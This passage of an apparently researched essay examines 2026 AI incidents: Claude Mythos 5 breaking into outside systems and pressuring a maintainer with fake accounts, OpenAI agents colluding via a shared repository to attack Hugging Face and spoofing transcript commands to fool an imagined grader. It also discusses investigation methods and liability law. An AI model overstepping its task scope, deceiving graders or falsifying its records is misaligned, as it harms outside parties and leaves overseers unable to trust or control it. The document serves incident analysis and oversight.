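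But the answers depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when told that its operators would not read the reply. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had authorization. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not cover them. This follow-up was leading and may have created the model's doubt rather than revealed it. Like a chatbot's explanation of its own mistakes, these answers are new text and may not describe what caused the original action.

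In a different test, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copy judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. In the original episode, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

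This is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognize the signs. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the fresh copy had not read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the original model a good reason to be skeptical at first.

This reason for assuming a simulation should have weakened as evidence accumulated. Suppose the prompt made the odds 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each new result was twice as likely if the internet was real. After seven independent results, the odds would be 128 to 99 in favor of the real internet. Actual results are not independent, since an elaborate simulation would get many details right at once. But Mythos 5 had hundreds of results and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

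Finally, Anthropic read the models' activations with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text suggested the environment was real, which might mean the model had doubts it did not write down.

These tools can produce made-up claims, though, and their output is hard to interpret. For example, one described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That could reveal a hidden motive or just summarize the argument the model was writing at the time. Anthropic calls the evidence from activations weak.

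Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since taking the chain of thought at face value had led to the July diagnosis. Resampling is sensitive to details of the setup, but it probably deserves the most weight in deciding what caused an action, because it is the only one of these methods that changes a suspected cause and measures what the model then does.

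### The same model in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in late July. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer never did.

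Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately enabled internet access in this test, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The system prompt that AISI published contains no claim that the model lacks internet access. A false claim of that kind was central to Anthropic's July explanation, yet Mythos 5 again decided here that real people were part of the exercise.

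AISI's first account was more cautious than Anthropic's. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as saying in August that it did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". AISI accepted that its own design choices had contributed. In some challenges, for example, the intended solution required a network that the instructions put off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with this flaw.

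In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the incident for AISI using a form of resampling suited to long tasks. A model can process only so much text at once, so the software periodically has it summarize its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and applied up to 16 edits to it, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. For each number of edits tested, they ran Mythos 5 from the summary 25 times, for up to 50 turns each, with simulated results.

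After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which implies a true rate of at least about 88%. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section explicitly telling it not to attack the maintainer, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

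Those numbers make the experiment look more clear-cut than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing. The edited summary also listed further moves against the maintainer among its next steps, which contradicted the prohibition in the same document. Operators would normally put a prohibition in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight. Still, a careful person who found both instructions in their notes would have stopped to ask.

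The summaries may have helped keep the error going. In the original versions, Mythos 5 had called the real people "personas", and Järviniemi and colleagues had to replace such words before they could begin. Each summary thus presented an earlier guess to the model as established fact.

Järviniemi and colleagues also cataloged 15 kinds of bad argument for the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. Because the mistakes all favored finishing the task, they suggest more than carelessness.

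Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from the choice of question, because when the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

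### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

The table shows why evidence of a fault in the test setup doesn't count against a fault in the models, or vice versa. In its July diagnosis, Anthropic weighed the two against each other as if it did.

| | Model stops when it reaches a real system | Model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment sealed | No harm | No outside harm, and the model's fault may go unnoticed |
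| Internet left open | The configuration error comes to light with little harm | Break-in |

The break-ins required both faults. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The evidence that a more careful model would have stopped is less direct, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 obeyed a clear warning in re-runs, which shows that stopping was possible.

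The misconfiguration therefore can't meaningfully be assigned a share of the cause, such as 60%. On the scale that Du and Chen devised for groups of agents, each fault would get the full grade of 1, because correcting either one alone would have prevented the outcome. Both faults need fixing. A company that only sealed its test environments would move from the bottom right of the table to the top right, where the model is just as reckless but has nothing real to attack. Customers might then be the first to discover the problem, although the filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked these particular attacks.

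Other causes, such as a lack of monitoring, don't fit in the table. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, identified this as the common failure in that summer's incidents, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic found that the live monitors it has since built would reliably have caught its models' behavior.

Some of the models also had no way to give up. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. It tried seven more times before the session ended, and broke into an outside system in the meantime. When Anthropic later gave the research model a way to quit without penalty, the model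 quit in every run within four turns of losing its target.

The prompts were another weak point because they did not list which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt that the internet is real.

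AISI's incident had a different mix of causes because internet access was an intended policy there. The main causes were that policy and the model's learned behavior, and flawed instructions contributed in some runs. AISI (2026) treats the alignment failure as one contributing cause alongside the security of its tests. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber testing.

### Looking for the origin in training

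Resampling can show what information a model responds to, but not how it learned to respond that way. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single origin.

It did find mild examples. Mythos 5 argued its way around a known constraint in roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes. In about 0.025%, it excused reckless or dishonest behavior by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. It was right about that in training, where the websites were mock-ups. A model that has spent most of its training in simulations might well assume it is in another one. But neither kind of reasoning became more common as training went on, so the rewards were not obviously encouraging either.

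The best lead is Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 before the release. One had been trained on exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. It released the other version, which staff found much more usable, although that version had done slightly worse in alignment tests. The difference in test results was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs.

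Anthropic later resumed training from a copy of the weights saved partway through, using more of these exercises. It then scored the results for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Common starting point | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment exercises | 2.8 |

A retraining experiment like this is much better evidence about training than a search of the records, and OpenAI did not report one for its goblins. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's behavior.

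The experiment does not prove that the omitted exercises would have prevented the incidents. The retrained copy had a broader set of exercises than Anthropic had originally left out, and the test covered only 12 scenarios. The two original versions also differed in another way. Anthropic had trained the released one to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which might have made it less likely to stop and check with someone.

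The recklessness still counts as learned behavior, since nobody at Anthropic seems to have wanted it. But as with GPT-4o's flattery, a full account also includes a choice that people made. Anthropic accepted a small and uncertain loss in alignment in exchange for a model that its staff preferred to use. To its credit, it published this, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

### Better behavior or better guesses about the test

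To see whether newer models have the same fault, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

The newer models have not clearly improved on the ones before Mythos 5, which was the exception. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored only 21% and 22%. A second set of tests checked whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary technical work. The rate was 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on these tests too, but its own chart shows 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

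Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, running each challenge two to five times per model. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Seldom suspected an alignment test (2% of runs) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
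| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Reached its text limit early in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that the results were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Usually held back because of practical obstacles |

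Mythos 5.1's rate of misbehavior was 33% in one study and 0.3% in the other. The studies measured different things, because Anthropic counted any severely harmful action and used a second model to try to provoke one. Neither figure predicts how often the model would misbehave in real work. The finding that Mythos 5 was the worst in both studies is more trustworthy, because it doesn't depend on which measure is used.

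A model's suspicions can distort such results in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may be more willing to attack, so the test overstates the danger. In Anthropic's exercise, every model that took a severely harmful action had first said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. But the test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave well when it suspects that its alignment is being tested.

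Anthropic suggests that better training may explain the newer models' results. AISI does not rule this out, but says the models may just have become better at recognizing alignment tests. Anthropic's retraining experiment gives some support to the training explanation. To check AISI's explanation, Anthropic could count how often the retrained copy and the released Mythos 5 mention being tested. If the retrained copy behaved better without mentioning tests more often, training would be the more likely reason, although a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

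An independent review may help settle some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents and is receiving AISI's transcripts, but neither review had published findings by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a related document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check the company's reading of the chain of thought. Repeating the resampling also requires access to the model without its usual safeguards, which few outsiders have.

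## Outside investigators, regulators and courts

Resampling can't show what the people at a company knew, what they approved or which warnings they set aside. Internal records that show this sometimes leak, as Meta's chatbot standards did. Otherwise the company has to agree to share them, or a regulator or court has to compel it to. The best-known example of what compelled disclosure can add comes from the car industry.

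### Volkswagen's defeat device

In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel vehicles sold in the United States. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both cars passed the standard laboratory test. The third vehicle, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the measuring equipment probably wasn't at fault.

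The tests showed a discrepancy but not its cause. For about a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were responsible. In December 2014 it recalled cars for repair. California's regulators tested repaired cars and found only limited improvement. They then checked Volkswagen's technical explanations, and none accounted for the results.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 18, 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a *defeat device* only after regulators made it clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The device was software that recognized an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the full emissions controls during a test but weakened them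 on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

The admission established that someone had designed the behavior, but not who. In October 2015, Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that "a couple of software engineers" were responsible. xAI similarly blamed one employee for Grok's instructions in February 2025. But Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, and the statement of facts it accepted included details that road tests could not have revealed. It described supervisors who had directed the cheating and helped to hide it, and employees who had destroyed documents as the investigation progressed.

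### When a trained model behaves differently under test

Ordinary software contains a condition only if somebody put it there. A carmaker can have an innocent reason to detect a laboratory test, since a car's stability control may misbehave when only two of its wheels are turning. Volkswagen's software was incriminating because it also changed the car's emissions when it detected a test, which is very hard to program by accident.

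A trained model can acquire a similar link without anyone writing or intending it. Tests often look different from real use, and a model may learn to act differently when it notices signs of a test. AISI raised this possibility about the newer Claude models. In a letter to OpenAI dated September 9, 2026, US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that the company had disclosed signs that its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, concealed its thinking when it knew that someone was monitoring it (Blumenthal, 2026).

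Invented figures illustrate how much weaker the inference becomes. In both cases, the investigator starts by assuming a 10% chance that the developer intended the difference.

| | Code that detects a test | Trained model that behaves differently under test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this evidence if intended | 80% | 80% |
| Probability of this evidence if not intended | 0.1% | 40% |
| Posterior probability of intention | 99% | 18% |

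The investigator would need evidence about the training to get from 18% to near 99%. Training examples or rewards that treated tests differently from real use would be good evidence, especially alongside messages explaining why. The investigator should also check the software around the model. If a router sent known safety testers' accounts to a better-behaved model, that rule would be ordinary code, and the reasoning from the Volkswagen case would fully apply.

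### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

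OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag". The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

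OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the chain of thought. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later.

METR found that most of the agents were more interested in how the test was scored than in stealing its answers, which early reports had described as their aim. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate a correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so they could have submitted the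 flags and passed.

To infer motives, the investigators studied 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. They had AI agents read the transcripts and label every reason each of the 100 gave.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
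| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate.

This method depends on the models' written reasoning, which had misled Anthropic about its own incidents in July, but the agents' actions give it some independent support. Several agents that were about to finish set up scripts to send details of the scoring process to the message board after they had shut down. This could make their own task fail, and they would never see the result, so it makes little sense unless the purpose was to help others understand the scorer.

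Resampling would have been a better test, but the investigators couldn't run the internal model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution.

The evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

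METR's findings suggest more than one cause. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, the shared repository let them communicate, and the models' learned behavior accounted for the rest. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions so readily. If so, part of the behavior came from an intended policy but appeared in a setting where OpenAI didn't want it. Investigating this was outside the agreed scope.

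### Falsified records

Some of the transcripts were false in places. The agents expected the imagined grader to read them, so they developed ways to make the recorded command differ from the one that ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had intercepted the command and substituted another.

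METR found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small and obvious experiments. The agents had to set up the trick in steps that remained visible, and they showed little tendency to falsify their chain of thought. In the reasoning the investigators read, the deception was always aimed at the automated grader, not people. The investigators found no successful attempt to erase earlier entries, but couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

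Falsified log entries can mislead any method that starts from a log. A replay of a falsified command would test something that never happened, and a tool that looks for the faulty step could identify the wrong one. Investigators can guard against this by recording each action somewhere the agent can't write and comparing copies made by different systems. The investigators did a version of this by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages, but because of gaps in individual transcripts, they had records of only slightly more than 90% of the activity.

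The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

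### Who set the terms

In July, before the visits began, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considered necessary or helpful. OpenAI provided only part of that access.

| METR's proposal | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model |
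| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retrain without parts of the data | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions covering the models involved, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. None concerned what OpenAI's staff had known or approved. The scope explicitly excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and how the behavior arose in training. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did, fairly good evidence about why, and almost no evidence about anyone's decisions.

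OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. One noted redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model, the kind of information an inquiry into learned behavior would need.

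Blumenthal objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the data to one week. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, so the activity went beyond what the investigation covered. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony.

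The investigators partly answered such criticism. OpenAI told them it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the repository that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. They had originally agreed on two days in the offices, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided much more. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It called the exercise an excellent precedent.

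These points show that OpenAI cooperated within the scope it had set, but the objection remains that the company under investigation set that scope. The investigators wrote that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

A company can also use its voluntary cooperation with one investigation as a reason to refuse other requests. US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, then complained in a later letter that the company had not released them and had instead pointed him to published material, including the METR investigation. A member of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter, but a committee can issue subpoenas. According to IAPP, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the company's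 role.

### Broader access at Anthropic

METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic for the Claude incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give "employee-like access" to a METR team assessing the company's risks more generally. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the details. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication but can still redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer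 data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

This is a real change. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, the company could have blocked the review entirely. Someone with a laptop on the internal network may also find a message that nobody would have thought to hand over, which matters for questions of intent. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily.

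Giving investigators better access doesn't always give the public more evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from the more limited review of its August report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of the redacted evidence.

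### Defects in American law

A court can order a company to produce documents and its staff to answer questions under oath. A denial under oath is more informative than a press statement because lying carries a risk of prosecution for perjury. But courts classify failures according to what a claimant has to prove, rather than as policy, learned behavior or bugs.

American product liability law, which varies by state, commonly separates two kinds of defect in the product itself. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a *design defect* if the design itself is unsafe, which in many states means that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A bottle with a crack in it has a manufacturing defect. If every bottle of that shape tends to crack, the design is defective. (Inadequate warnings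 are a separate ground for liability.)

A deliberate policy fits easily into the second category, design defects. If a company shortens its safety checks to save time, a claimant can argue that keeping the longer checks was a reasonable alternative. Bugs and learned behavior are harder to place because they resemble both manufacturing and design defects. They depart from what the developer intended, like a manufacturing defect, but every copy of the software has the same fault, as Floridi and colleagues point out, like a design defect. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, but every user received the same weights.

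Whether AI software counts as a product is also disputed. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed to the extent they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

Sometimes a claimant doesn't have to identify the fault. Under the *malfunction doctrine*, a court may infer a defect if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect and other causes don't fully explain this one. In 2013, a federal judge let a lawsuit over a Toyota's sudden acceleration go to trial although the claimant's experts couldn't identify the exact software error. The doctrine helps people who have only black-box access. It also lets a victim win without anyone discovering whether the cause was a bug, a policy or something the model learned.

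Intention matters more when a claimant asks for punitive damages. In California, a claimant who relies on malice must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant meant to cause injury or acted despicably, with a willful and conscious disregard for people's safety. Knobe's chairman, who foresaw the harm and didn't care, might well meet that test without wanting it. To recover punitive damages from a company for an employee's conduct, the claimant must usually also connect an officer, director or managing agent to that conduct, for example by showing that one of them authorized or ratified it. Conduct approved in this way is close to the definition of an intended policy, and the obvious evidence of approval is in approval records and internal messages.

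### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault or intention. The directive makes these three elements easier to prove.

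- A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
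- If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume the defect, the link or both.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to investigate thoroughly and reveal what it finds. If it stays silent, it could lose the case. A developer that can show which component failed may be able to pass responsibility to a supplier or prove that something else caused the damage.

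The cause can still decide whether a company is liable, because a company generally escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict this defense. A developer would find it hard to use for a coding error that a routine test would have caught. It might be more persuasive for a learned behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. The defense is weakest for a deliberate policy, since the company already knew about it.

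The directive doesn't cover many of the failures that annoy users. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. A programmer who lost a day to Claude Code's caching bug would have no claim, and neither would Hugging Face, because it is a company.

### Which incident reports must name a cause

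Reporting laws could give investigators evidence before a lawsuit begins. Fortune (2026) observed that the public knew about the July break-ins only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution could have required them to. New laws partly change this, but most require a description of the incident but not an explanation of why it happened.

| Rule | Current date | Deadline | Cause required? |
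|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Tied to high-risk rules, most of which negotiators agreed to delay until December 2027 | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread incidents | Not in those words, but the provider must investigate |
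| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use by companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |

A developer reporting a critical safety incident under SB 53 must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's law has similar requirements. A developer could meet these requirements without saying whether anyone had approved the behavior.

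SB 53's definitions are also narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. They include a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies, because the agents were mainly trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist.

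Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The ordinary reporting deadline depends on when the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the harm and the system as a whole, rather than a particular component or decision. After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, which keeps a hasty fix from destroying evidence. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for most uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

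The code of practice comes closest to requiring a real explanation. Companies that signed its safety chapter agree to provide a root cause analysis of a serious incident, covering the inputs and outputs that led to it and any safeguards that failed. Even the code doesn't specifically require the name or role of the person who approved a release.

It is hard to explain an incident reliably on a short deadline. Anthropic published its first diagnosis of the Claude incidents quickly and reversed it within six weeks. If a law required companies to name a cause within 72 hours, they would often guess, and might then feel obliged to defend the guess. A better law would require them to report the facts at once and the cause later, and to correct the report if it was wrong.

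### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company.

Several facts in METR's investigation are relevant to this, whether or not the state relies on them. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On June 26, an agent gained administrator access to the shared repository. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage there, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability and switched to a fresh copy of the repository. On July 7, it approved a restart, and within about a day agents were exchanging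 messages again.

The state could argue that OpenAI had seen the warning signs and restarted too soon. OpenAI could reply that it had found a specific vulnerability and acted on it, and that message boards for cheating on tests didn't make an attack on an outside company predictable. The outcome may depend on what the people who approved the restart had read. The attack would have been harder for them to foresee if they knew only about an outage than if they knew that agents had been coordinating for weeks. An OpenAI employee quoted in Blumenthal's letter said that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while", but it isn't clear from the letter who knew about them.

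Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. That delay in detection supports a claim of inadequate safeguards, but it also makes it less likely that anyone at OpenAI knowingly let the attack continue.

If the case reaches *discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, California can ask for the July 7 approval, the messages around it and the findings of the July 5 investigation. It can also question the people involved under oath. The public may not see much of this. Courts often keep trade secrets confidential, companies can withhold privileged communications with their lawyers, and a settlement could end the case before a trial. Witnesses may also have forgotten, or never known, why a decision was made.
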